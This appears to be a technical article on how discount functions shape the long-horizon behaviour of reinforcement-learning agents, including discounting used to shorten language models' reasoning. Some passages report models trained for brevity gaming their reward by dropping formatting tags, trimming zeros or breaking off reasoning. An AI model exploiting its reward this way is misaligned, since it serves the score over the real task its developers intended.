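# How the choice of discount function shapes the long-horizon behaviour of learned agents

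## What a discount function is and where it acts

A discount function sets the weight a reward gets according to when it arrives. Economists use discount functions to model how people trade present consumption against future consumption, and computer scientists build them into agents that learn by trial and error. The weight almost always falls with time, so a reward a thousand steps away adds less to an agent's total than the same reward now. The choice of function most affects long-range behaviour, such as whether an agent gives up a small reward now for a larger one much later, and how long a delay it will accept.

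### The agent and its return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from numerical rewards. In each state, the program, called the agent, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process. For example, the agent might be a robot that collects empty cans and earns one point per can. Its state might be its battery charge, and its actions might be to search, wait or recharge. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

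That leaves open how to add them up. The standard answer is the discounted return. If r₀ is the reward the agent collects now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. Closer to 1, distant rewards weigh more. Suppose an agent can take one point now or walk t steps to collect ten. With γ = 0.9 the walk is worth it up to 21 steps. With γ = 0.99 it is worth it up to 229.

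The economist Paul Samuelson wrote down this formula in 1937, in what became the discounted utility model. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) reconstructs his aim as measuring the satisfaction a person gets from income. Samuelson imagined someone who receives a lump sum and spends it over a period while the unspent part earns interest. He assumed that this person maximises the integral of U(x)e^(−πt), where U(x) is the satisfaction from spending at rate x and π is a constant discount rate. He could then infer the shape of U from the person's actual spending over time. He discounted satisfactions at different dates to make them comparable. With γ = e^(−π), his weights are the same as those in the return above.

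Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral. He started from people's choices and inferred something about them. A designer of learning agents instead writes down the function first and hopes that the agent's choices will follow from it.

### The main discount functions

The weights need not be powers of γ. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) treats the general case, in which the weight may depend both on when the reward arrives and on when the agent is deciding. In practice, most discount functions measure time in one of two ways. Some use the delay from the present, so the whole curve moves forward with the agent. Others use the reward's date, counted from the start of the agent's life, so a reward at step 500 carries the same weight whether the agent considers it at step 1 or step 499. In the table, t is the delay and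 n is the date.

| Discounting | Weight of a reward | Sum of all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (geometric) | γ^t | finite |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1+kt), with k > 0 | infinite |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | 1 now, then βδ^t for every later step | finite |
| Power | n^(−α), with α > 1 | finite |
| Sliding horizon | 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | finite |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 up to date m, then 0 | finite |
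| None | 1 always | infinite |

Exponential discounting comes out the same on either clock. Moving the starting point multiplies every weight by one constant, and a constant does not change which policy scores highest. (This is also why an exponential agent is time consistent, meaning that it sticks to its plans unless it learns something new.)

A hyperbolic discount function falls fast at first and more slowly later. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted in roughly this way. Over short delays, the function can be hard to tell apart from an exponential one. With γ = 0.99 for the exponential and k = 0.01 for the hyperbolic, both weights are 0.99 to two decimal places after one step. After 100 steps the exponential weight is 0.37 and the hyperbolic weight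 is 0.50. After 1,000 steps they are 0.00004 and 0.09, so the hyperbolic weight is about two thousand times larger. Two agents with these functions could therefore behave alike in any test that lasts a few dozen steps but disagree sharply about a project that takes a thousand. Given a choice between one point now and ten points later, the hyperbolic agent would wait up to 900 steps for the ten.

The quasi-hyperbolic function is a cruder version that economists find easier to handle. Harris and Laibson, in *Instantaneous Gratification*, write its weights as 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …, with β below 1. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99, for example, a reward delayed by one step loses about 31% of its weight, and each further step removes only 1% of what remains. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, summarise one of the main results, that people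 with such preferences save less than exponential discounters would, even if they foresee their own impatience. They also describe models in which the discount factor varies with the agent's state, and which still have well-behaved solutions if the factor averages below 1 in the long run.

Reinforcement learning still usually uses a constant γ, partly because it simplifies the arithmetic. Under exponential discounting, the current return equals the current reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so an algorithm can learn from one step at a time without tracking how long ago a plan was made. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, set other discount functions aside because they lack such conveniences.

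A designer can also do without a discount function. Any preference for speed then has to come from the rewards or the environment, for instance from a small penalty for every step. Lattimore and Hutter find this elegant, since an environment can express far more complicated preferences about time than a list of weights can. They also point out that the designer gives up an explicit way to adjust how myopic the agent is. Where the undiscounted sum would be infinite, researchers often maximise the average reward per step instead. Over an endless future, that average is unaffected by anything the agent earns or loses during a finite opening stretch, however large.

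### The effective horizon

The effective horizon is the rough number of steps ahead that still matter to the agent. For exponential discounting, the usual figure is 1/(1−γ), which is also the sum of all the weights. That gives 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999, so small changes in γ near 1 greatly change the horizon.

The horizon is only a rough measure, because papers define its cut-off differently. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, counts the steps until half of the remaining weight has passed, which is 69 at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a horizon that covers all but an adjustable share ε of the weight, which is 459 steps when ε is 1%. Dewanto and Gallagher bound the return that an agent could lose by ignoring everything beyond some step. If no reward exceeds 1 and the tolerable loss is 0.01,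 the cut-off is 917 steps. So a statement that an agent "looks 100 steps ahead" is accurate only to within about a factor of ten, and large rewards well past the nominal horizon can still change a decision.

Under exponential discounting, the horizon stays the same length as the agent ages, while under power discounting it grows. With weights of roughly 1/n², half of the remaining weight always lies within the next n steps, so an agent looks about 100 steps ahead at step 100 and about 10,000 ahead at step 10,000. If the exponent α is 1.5 instead of 2, that span is three times the agent's age. Hutter likes power discounting because it doesn't require choosing a time-scale in advance, and he remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have already lived. With a fixed lifetime, the horizon shrinks to zero as the end date approaches.

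Plain hyperbolic discounting has no effective horizon in this sense. Its weights add up to infinity, so there is no step by which half the total has accumulated. With k = 0.01, the first 1,000 steps carry a total weight of about 240, and the steps from 1,000 to 10,000 carry about 222 more. The far future never becomes negligible in total, even though each single step does. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the hyperbolic value of a task can be infinite, and that raising 1+kt to a power above 1 keeps it finite when rewards are bounded.

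### Why discount at all

The oldest concern about leaving rewards undiscounted is that their total can be infinite. An agent that earns one point per step forever has an infinite return, and so does an agent that earns two, so their returns can't be used to rank them. With γ = 0.99 the totals are 100 and 200. Hutter gives an example in which the lack of discounting also affects what the agent does. An agent can claim a single prize at any time, and the prize is worth (k−1)/k if claimed at cycle k, which is 0.5 at cycle 2 and 0.99 at cycle 100. Because the prize keeps growing, an agent with no discount and no end date waits forever and collects nothing. An agent with γ = 0.99 claims the prize at cycle 10 or 11.

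Discounting can also represent the risk that a run ends early. Suppose something outside the agent's control, such as an engine failure or a person switching the robot off, ends the run with probability 1−γ at every step. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the expected undiscounted sum of rewards then equals the discounted return. This equality requires the risk to be constant, known and independent of the agent's actions. Uncertainty about the size of the risk can lead to hyperbolic weights instead.

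In some tasks, earlier rewards are worth more. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to an interest rate of about 1% per step, which may suit a financial application. In a maze where the only reward is one point at the exit, an undiscounted agent scores the same whether it leaves in 10 steps or in 1,000. With γ = 0.99, leaving in 10 steps is worth 0.90 and leaving in 1,000 is worth 0.00004.

The remaining reason concerns the learner rather than the task. Many algorithms estimate each state's value, the return the agent can expect from there, and improve the estimate in repeated passes. With discounting, each full pass of the basic method multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the estimates converge. A lower γ also makes them less noisy but adds some bias.

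Dewanto and Gallagher divide this list into two kinds of discount. When money earns interest or a machine may break down, the discount is part of the environment, and an agent that ignored it would be solving the wrong problem. When the discount only keeps sums finite or helps the algorithm, they call it artificial, because it is part of the solution method. Both kinds are written as γ, so a reader of the code may not be able to tell which one the programmer meant.

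### Three meanings of an agent's time preference

The phrase "the agent's time preference" can refer to three things. The first is the objective that the designer wants maximised. A designer who judges a game-playing agent by its final score has an objective with no discounting, since a point in the last minute counts as much as a point in the first. The second is the training discount, the function that the designer writes into the formal objective or the learning algorithm. The third is the acquired time preference, the weighting of sooner against later that the trained system shows in its choices.

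The discount used in training routinely doesn't match the designer's aim. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) examine methods in which a critic estimates values and an actor uses those estimates to adjust the policy. They give separate discount factors to the objective, the critic and the actor. In theory the three should be equal, but practitioners usually report the undiscounted score, train the critic with a factor below 1, and leave the discount out of the actor's updates.

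The mismatch can be calculated for the simulated robots in that study, whose episodes (single runs, from start to reset) last at most 1,000 steps. With a factor of 0.99, a critic at the start of an episode gives a reward at step 900 a weight of about 0.0001, while the reported score gives it a weight of 1. On the actor's side, the theory for a discounted objective would scale down the update from step 500 to less than 1% of the update from the first step, but common implementations apply both at full strength. Zhang and colleagues describe what such an update optimises as an open problem, so a designer cannot always infer the effective objective from the settings.

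A discount factor picked to keep training stable can also change what the agent does. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) points out that Sarsa and Q-learning, two standard algorithms that learn the values of actions, find different policies under different discount factors and do not maximise average reward. Fedus and colleagues say more generally that both the size of γ and the shape of the discount function act as prior assumptions about what sort of solution the agent will learn.

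The acquired time preference is harder to measure because a trained policy maps states to actions, and γ need not appear anywhere in it. An observer has to infer the preference from behaviour, much as Samuelson inferred satisfaction from spending. Schultheis and colleagues do this by estimating the parameters of a discount function from a record of decisions, and they test the method on two simulated problems. Economists have found such inference hard to do reliably with people. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) review three decades of these studies, report "spectacular variation" in the implied discount rates, and insist on separating time preference from other influences on choices over time. Trained agents require the same separation. An agent that takes the earlier reward may discount steeply, but it may also predict that the later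 reward will never come, or it may not have learned how to reach it.

Designers choose the objective and the training discount directly, but the agent acquires its time preference through training. If the algorithm finds the exact optimal policy for the discounted return, and the agent then acts in the same environment that training assumed, its choices fit the discount function by definition. Real training does not fully meet either condition, so controlling the objective and the training discount may not give designers control over the preference that the finished system acts on.

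## Setting the discount factor

Designers usually raise γ when they want a more far-sighted agent. In a decision problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stays the same over a range of γ and changes only at particular values. A small increase in γ therefore usually has no effect on an optimal agent, but it can change the agent's behaviour substantially if it crosses one of those values.

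### Where the optimal policy switches

Suppose an agent can collect a reward r now or a larger reward R after n steps. The larger reward is worth γⁿR at the moment of choice, so the agent should wait if γⁿR is more than r. The two options are equal at

γ* = (r/R)^(1/n)

which is the switching point. For 10 now against 100 in 50 steps, γ* is 0.955. At γ = 0.95 the delayed 100 is worth 7.7, and the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.96 it is worth 13.0, and the agent waits. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.95 makes no difference to this choice, and neither does raising it from 0.96 to 0.999. If the delay is 500 steps, the switching point moves up to 0.995.

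The effective horizons at these two switching points are about 22 and 217 steps. The horizon at the switching point is generally about n / ln(R/r), so it grows in proportion to the delay but shrinks only slowly as the larger reward increases. To make up for the longer delay while keeping γ at 0.955, a designer would have to raise the larger reward from 100 to 100 billion.

The same formula covers rewards that go on forever. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, studies an agent that can stay where it is and collect a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place that pays 1 at every step. The switching point, above which the agent walks, is γ = ε^(1/H). Denis remarks that people often set γ around 0.9 without giving a reason. If the better place is 100 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 a nearby reward of 0.00003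 per step is enough to keep the agent where it is. If the better place is 10,000 steps away and the nearby reward is 0.01, the switching point is 0.9995, and a γ picked at random between 0 and 1 has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of exceeding it.

The jumps occur because a finite problem has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. Each policy's return is a smooth curve in γ, and the optimal agent follows the policy with the highest return. Two curves cross at isolated points, and the same policy stays optimal between crossings. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives the general result that the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy.

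A policy can also stop being optimal as the discount factor γ rises, then become optimal again. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) gives an example with three options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives 6 after one step and −8 a step later, so its return is 6γ − 8γ². The third gives 8/3 after one step and −16/9 a step later. The first option is best when γ is below 1/4, the second is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first is best again above 1/2. A designer who raised γ from 0.2 to 0.4 to make the agent more far-sighted would get the second option, which has the lowest undiscounted total of the three, −2.

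Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that there is no limit to the number of such reversals. For any even number of switching points, chosen anywhere between 0 and 1, they can construct a problem with just two policies where the optimal policy changes at each point. So an agent that behaves the same way at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may behave differently at γ = 0.95.

Descartes' rule of signs gives a quick limit on how many times the preference between two plans can switch as the discount factor changes. If one plan's rewards are subtracted from the other's at each step, the number of switching points is at most the number of times the difference changes sign. A choice between a small reward now and a large one later gives one sign change, and so one switching point. Plans with early rewards and later penalties can give more.

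### Blackwell optimality

If there are finitely many switching points, the optimal policy stays the same for every γ between the last one and 1. A policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. Blackwell optimality suits a designer who cares about the long run and has no natural interest rate to build in. It can also distinguish between policies with the same average reward per step. In a maze that gives one point at the exit and nothing afterwards, every policy has an average reward of zero, but only a policy that takes the quickest way out is Blackwell optimal.

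Grand-Clément and Petrik present the proof that such a threshold exists. Since a return is the current reward plus γ times the next return, a fixed policy's values satisfy one linear equation per state, and each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values in a state is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. With finitely many policies and states, there are only finitely many values of γ below 1 at which two policies can change order. Above the largest of these, the same policy remains best.

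The argument fails when the number of states is infinite. In Hutter's example, a prize is worth (k−1)/k if the agent claims it at cycle k. The agent switches from claiming at cycle k to claiming at cycle k+1 when γ rises above 1 − 1/k². There are infinitely many of these thresholds and they approach 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

For finite problems, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the threshold, which they call the Blackwell discount factor, as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the example with three options, the threshold is 3/4 rather than 1/2. The first option is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but at exactly γ = 3/4 the third option ties with it, so an algorithm run at that value could return either.

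Designers seldom know this threshold. Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a formula for a value of γ that is certain to be high enough, based on the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator for the transition probabilities. For a problem with no randomness, five states and whole-number rewards of up to 10, the formula gives 1 minus about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵², which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to 1. The formula has to cover the worst case, so the true threshold for most problems of this size will be far lower.

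Some problems do need very long horizons. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) improve on the earlier formulas and review the known hard examples in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*. In some problems with random transitions, the effective horizon at the threshold grows roughly as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states, so three more states can double the horizon the agent needs. Their bounds still require known limits on the rewards and transition probabilities, and they note that no bound is possible without some such assumption.

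An agent that learns by trial and error usually starts without those numbers, and data may not be enough. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) cites a result by Boone and Gaujal that, in environments without randomness, a learner can identify a Blackwell optimal policy from samples only under certain conditions. One condition is that no two policies with the best long-run average reward tie for the best early rewards, since samples can't distinguish an exact tie from a very small difference.

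Setting γ extremely high to be safe makes a problem much harder to solve. Allamigeon and colleagues note that standard methods for a known problem need a number of iterations roughly proportional to 1/(1−γ), and that some methods for an unknown problem scale with the cube of 1/(1−γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first figure by ten and the second by a thousand.

A γ on the correct side of a switching point may not be enough either. At γ = 0.955, waiting 50 steps for the 100 is worth 10.004, against 10 for the immediate reward. Many algorithms guarantee only a return within some tolerance of the best, and either choice would meet that guarantee. Denis ran algorithms with such guarantees on long-horizon problems and found that a policy that was nearly optimal by the algorithm's own measure could fail to reach the best long-run average.

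### Discounting the reasoning of language models

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a discount factor below 1 to shorten language models' reasoning without losing accuracy. Many language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computing time. Reinforcement learning makes such models more accurate but can also make their responses longer.

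In this set-up, each token is one step. When the response ends, an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected return without discounting is therefore the probability of a correct answer. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, a correct response that ends at step τ has a return of γ^(τ−1).

To see what happens near γ = 1, Ayoub and colleagues expand the expected return around that point. Let p be the probability of a correct answer, L the average length of the correct responses and H the maximum length. Then

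expected return = p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)] + error

where the error is at most ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)². As γ approaches 1, the return approaches p, so accuracy comes first. Length enters through the next term, which shrinks in proportion to 1−γ, and so it decides only between policies that are equally accurate. The average L leaves out wrong answers, because they earn nothing at any length. The discount therefore gives a model no direct reason to abandon a hopeless attempt early, as a charge on every token would.

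Ayoub and colleagues' main theorem, which follows from this expansion, is that every Blackwell optimal policy is a shortest-path policy. Such a policy has the highest accuracy of any policy the model can express and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses on average. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were more accurate, the first term would give it a higher return at every γ close enough to 1. If another policy were equally accurate but had shorter correct responses on average, the second term would do the same. The theorem assumes that the model can express only finitely many policies, which holds for a deployed model that always picks its most likely token and has a maximum response length.

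So up to a point, reasoning can be shortened without a loss in performance. The theorem doesn't show how far below 1 γ can go before performance drops, and the expansion is a close approximation only in a narrow range near γ = 1. With a maximum of 2,048 tokens, one of the limits used in the paper, the bound on the error falls below 0.01 only when γ is above about 0.99993.

Ayoub and colleagues show the danger of a lower γ with three policies. Two always succeed in three or four steps and differ only in how often they need the fourth. The third stops after two steps and succeeds with probability p. For any γ between 0 and 1, the quicker reliable policy scores higher than the slower one, but if γ is too low, the unreliable policy scores higher than both. For example, if the quicker reliable policy needs the fourth step half the time and p is 0.9, the unreliable policy scores highest when γ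 is below 0.932.

With responses of a realistic length, the switching point is much closer to 1. Take an invented case in which one policy is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 80% of the time and uses 200. The accurate policy has the higher return if

0.9 × γ^1000 > 0.8 × γ^200

which means that γ^800 must exceed 8/9, and so γ must exceed about 0.99985. That is an effective horizon of 6,800 tokens, nearly seven times the length of the longer response. A discount factor of 0.999 may sound patient, but it gives the accurate policy a score of 0.33 and the hasty one 0.65. If the accuracies were 90% and 89%, γ would have to be above 0.999986 to protect the last percentage point.

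The switching point also varies from question to question. Ayoub and colleagues point out that for any finite set of questions, a γ above the highest switching point is safe for all of them. The highest switching point probably comes from a question that needs long reasoning, so a γ that is harmless on school arithmetic could cut short the reasoning on a difficult proof.

### How the experiment was run and what it found

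Ayoub and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same question and learns to make those that score above the group's average more likely. They discounted only the reward for correctness, not the reward for proper formatting, and based the discount only on the tokens in the reasoning part of the response. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker needed, or saved tokens by dropping zeros from long numbers.

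Ayoub and colleagues took two further precautions during training. A model pushed to be brief can collapse, which means it learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason. To prevent this, they penalised each update for moving the model too far from a recent copy, which they refreshed as training went on. Shorter responses also provide less training data, so the team adjusted the number of responses per question where necessary to ensure that the discounted and undiscounted runs processed similar amounts of text.

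They tried several values of γ for each model and dataset, and kept the one with the shortest responses among those that at least matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training. They trained two smaller models on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder dataset. They trained two larger models on a separate collection of maths problems and tested them on four other benchmarks. The table gives first-attempt accuracy and average response length.

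| Model | Test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
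| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became shorter in all twelve comparisons, by between 13% and 43%. On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy changed by less than 0.3 percentage points. Those figures are the most reliable because they average over three training runs and ten evaluations of each trained model. The larger gains are less reliable. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Phi-4's improvement there amounts to fewer than two problems. On the Olympiad problems, both models lost a little accuracy.

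Ayoub and colleagues looked for a γ that left training accuracy intact, and found one each time. The table is therefore good evidence that a free range exists below γ = 1 for these models and tasks, as the theorem predicts, but it doesn't show that a designer could pick a value in advance and expect it to be in that range.

In a separate sweep over the discount factor γ, Ayoub and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the responses, but strong discounting reduced accuracy. The theory predicts that behaviour on any single question switches suddenly at some discount factor. Because this point differs between questions, the switches can add up to a gradual decline across a benchmark, so average accuracy may slip a little while behaviour on some questions has changed completely.

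### Current practice in language-model training

Most language-model training does not discount rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that researchers rarely try other values. Every response has a maximum length, so the return stays finite without a discount. The reward usually comes once, at the end, and with γ = 1 it counts the same however long the response was. Developers who want shorter responses tend to change the reward rather than lower γ. Some give zero reward to any response over a token limit and tighten the limit as training proceeds, while others subtract a penalty that grows with the number of tokens over the limit.

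For agents that act over many turns, the choice of algorithm can fix γ without anyone deciding its value. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) explain that a common way to apply GRPO to such agents treats the whole interaction as a single action. With only one step, the discount factor is effectively 1, so the agent has no incentive to finish quickly.

Liu and colleagues used a different algorithm to test what a lower γ would do. They trained a small language model to guess a number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and takes at most six guesses. The model learned this strategy with γ = 0.9. In the example they print for γ = 0.999, it repeated an earlier guess and used all ten guesses without finding the number.

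The strength of the training signal is a more likely explanation for this result than switching points, which can't explain it because binary search is optimal at every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, success on the sixth guess earns 0.59 and success on the tenth earns 0.39. At γ = 0.999, they earn 0.995 and 0.991, a difference that can easily be lost in training noise. Raising γ to keep the wrong policy from being optimal can therefore make the right policy hard to learn.

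The discount factor of 0.9 in this experiment applies to each turn, whereas Ayoub and colleagues discount each token. If a turn takes 200 tokens, a factor of 0.9 per turn corresponds to 0.99947 per token. Discount factors from two systems can be compared only after converting them to the same time step.

In one variant, *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026), the discount depends on how much the model writes. *SHAPE* cuts each response into segments at the points where the model is most uncertain about the next token. At each cut, it estimates the chance of success by having the model answer immediately several times. A segment that raises this chance from Φ to Φ′ earns a bonus proportional to γₖΦ′ − Φ. The factor γₖ falls linearly with the segment's length, from 1 down to a floor of 0.9 at a chosen reference length. If the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the bonus before scaling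 is 0.30 for a very short segment, 0.26 at half the reference length and 0.22 at the full length. The deduction for length grows with the chance of success, so the model can still explore early on, when that chance is low.

On five maths benchmarks, this method raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and cut tokens by 23% to 32%. Not all of the token reduction comes from the discount. An earlier method called MRT, which also scores intermediate steps but has no length discount, had already cut tokens by 24% on one of the models, against 32% for the new method. In a more direct test of the discount, replacing the variable factor with a fixed 0.9 made responses 13% and 22% longer on two of the benchmarks.

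The floor also matters. When Ai and colleagues lowered it to 0.7, responses became about a further quarter shorter and performance collapsed, because the model avoided the deduction by breaking off its reasoning. They had proved that, with their settings, any correct response scores higher than any incorrect one. But the proof compares single responses, so it doesn't rule out a quicker policy scoring higher overall despite being wrong more often, as the hasty policy does at γ = 0.999 in the invented case above.

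### A procedure for choosing γ

A designer can do much of the work of choosing a discount factor before training starts. The first step is to list the policies the agent might plausibly learn, both intended and unintended, and estimate what each would earn and when. Where success is uncertain, the reward should be multiplied by the probability of success. For example, the intended policy might earn 100 after 50 steps, while one unintended policy earns 10 immediately and another takes a detour that earns 1,000 after 2,000 steps.

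The next step is to compute the switching points between the intended policy and each of the others. The agent prefers the intended policy to the immediate 10 when γ is above 0.955, and to the detour when γ is below 0.9988. The intended policy is optimal for any γ between these values, which correspond to effective horizons of about 22 and 850 steps. A value near the middle of that range is safer than one near either end, where two policies have almost equal returns and a learner may confuse them.

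Sometimes there is no such range. If the intended policy yielded a reward of 20 after 100 steps and the detour yielded 1,000 after 400, γ would have to be above 0.993 for the intended policy to beat the immediate reward and below 0.987 for it to beat the detour. No discount factor would make the intended policy optimal, so the designer would have to change the rewards, the environment or the shape of the discount function.

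The last task is to train agents at several values of γ inside, below and above the range, with more than one run at each. These values are better spaced by effective horizon than by γ. Horizons of 10, 20, 40 and so on up to 1,280 steps would cover the first example well, whereas γ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 would all fall below the first switching point. At each value, the designer should record the agent's behaviour and its score on the real objective, as Ayoub and colleagues did with undiscounted accuracy.

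If behaviour changes at an unexpected value of γ, the designer can compare the trained agent's return at that γ with the return the intended policy would achieve. If the agent's return is higher, the agent has found a policy that was missing from the list. If it is lower, training failed to find the better, intended policy, so moving γ across a switching point will not fix the problem.

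## Checking where exponential discounting gives the wrong behaviour

Exponential discounting can produce the wrong behaviour even when the agent follows the optimal policy for its γ. The agent may never go to a goal it could reach, or it may ignore a disaster because the disaster is far off. In tasks without an end, there may be no best policy for the agent to learn. Some reasonable preferences don't fit any constant γ.

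### Goals that the agent never reaches

Robot planners usually assign penalties, such as for time or energy used, and look for the route to a goal with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a robot can also stand still for a small penalty c per step. Without discounting, the total penalty for standing still forever is infinite, so any route with a finite total is better. With a discount factor γ < 1, that total is only c/(1−γ). If every route to the goal has a higher discounted penalty than this, the optimal policy is never to go.

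*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The robot starts at 0, the goal is 5, and each action moves the robot one state left or right. A step from state x costs x+1, so the whole route costs 1+2+3+4+5 = 15 before discounting. Moving left at state 0 leaves the robot where it is and costs 1. At γ = 0.9, staying at 0 forever has a discounted cost of 10 and the route has a discounted cost of 11.4, so the optimal robot stays. At γ = 0.95, staying costs 20 and the route costs 13.1, so the optimal robot goes to the goal. The optimal behaviour switches at a γ of about 0.916.

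The failure also depends on where the robot starts. At γ = 0.9, a robot starting at state 1 turns back, but one starting at state 2 continues to the goal. It has already passed the low-penalty steps, and the discounted penalty would be 12.9 for retreating and 10.7 for continuing. A test that starts halfway along would therefore miss the problem. A better test starts the agent from every state, or a wide sample of them, lets it run far past its effective horizon, and records how often it reaches the goal and its total undiscounted penalty.

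This problem occurs because travelling has a higher cost per step than waiting. If every step had the same cost, going to the goal would have a lower discounted cost than waiting at any γ between 0 and 1. But Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever the robot can either reach the goal or follow a loop that misses it, some combination of step costs and discount factor makes the loop optimal.

They prefer to fix this by leaving the real costs undiscounted and adding an action at the goal that stops all further costs. The route then has a total cost of 15, while staying away has an infinite cost. They regard moving γ closer to 1 as a heuristic, because the designer is only hoping that it is close enough.

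They also consider minimising the average cost per step over an endless series of trips, where the robot returns to the start after each arrival. On its own, this doesn't fix the example. A trip costs 15 over six steps, counting the return, or 2.5 per step, while standing still costs 1 per step. The designer has to add a bonus of more than 9 for arriving. The bonus can also be too large. If there were a shortcut that cost 20 but took only three moves, a bonus above 30 would make the robot take it, because it could then collect the bonus more often.

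### Harms too distant to matter

At γ = 0.99, a loss of 1,000 at step 1,000 is discounted to 0.04, so an agent would accept it in exchange for a reward of 0.05 now. It would accept the same loss for an immediate reward of 1 if the loss were more than 687 steps away. Raising the loss to 10,000 extends that limit by only 229 steps, so larger penalties help little, just as larger distant rewards help little.

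Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, study such trades in a model with two states. In the prosperous state, a society can put low pressure on its environment and receive a modest reward r_l, or put high pressure on it and receive a larger reward r_h. High pressure causes a collapse with probability δ per step. The degraded state pays nothing, and under low pressure the environment recovers with probability ρ per step. The cautious policy always uses low pressure, while the risky policy uses high pressure whenever times are good. The risky policy is optimal if

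r_h(1−δ)(1−γ(1−ρ)) > r_l(1−γ(1−δ−ρ))

If recovery is impossible and the modest reward is half the larger one, the risky policy is optimal when the effective horizon is shorter than the average time to collapse. For example, suppose the average time to collapse is 50 years and γ = 0.95 per year. If values are scaled so that receiving r_h forever is worth 1, the risky policy is worth 0.71 and the cautious one 0.5. Yet the environment has only about a 2% chance of surviving 200 years of the risky policy, and there is no reward after it collapses.

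Barfuss and colleagues apply the model to three real systems, using rough time-scales for each. The last column follows from their formula, again with r_l set to half of r_h.

| System | Average time to collapse | Average time to recover | Caution is optimal above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 50 years | practically never | γ = 0.980 |
| Fisheries | 20 years | 50 years | γ = 0.968 |
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | γ = 0.993 |

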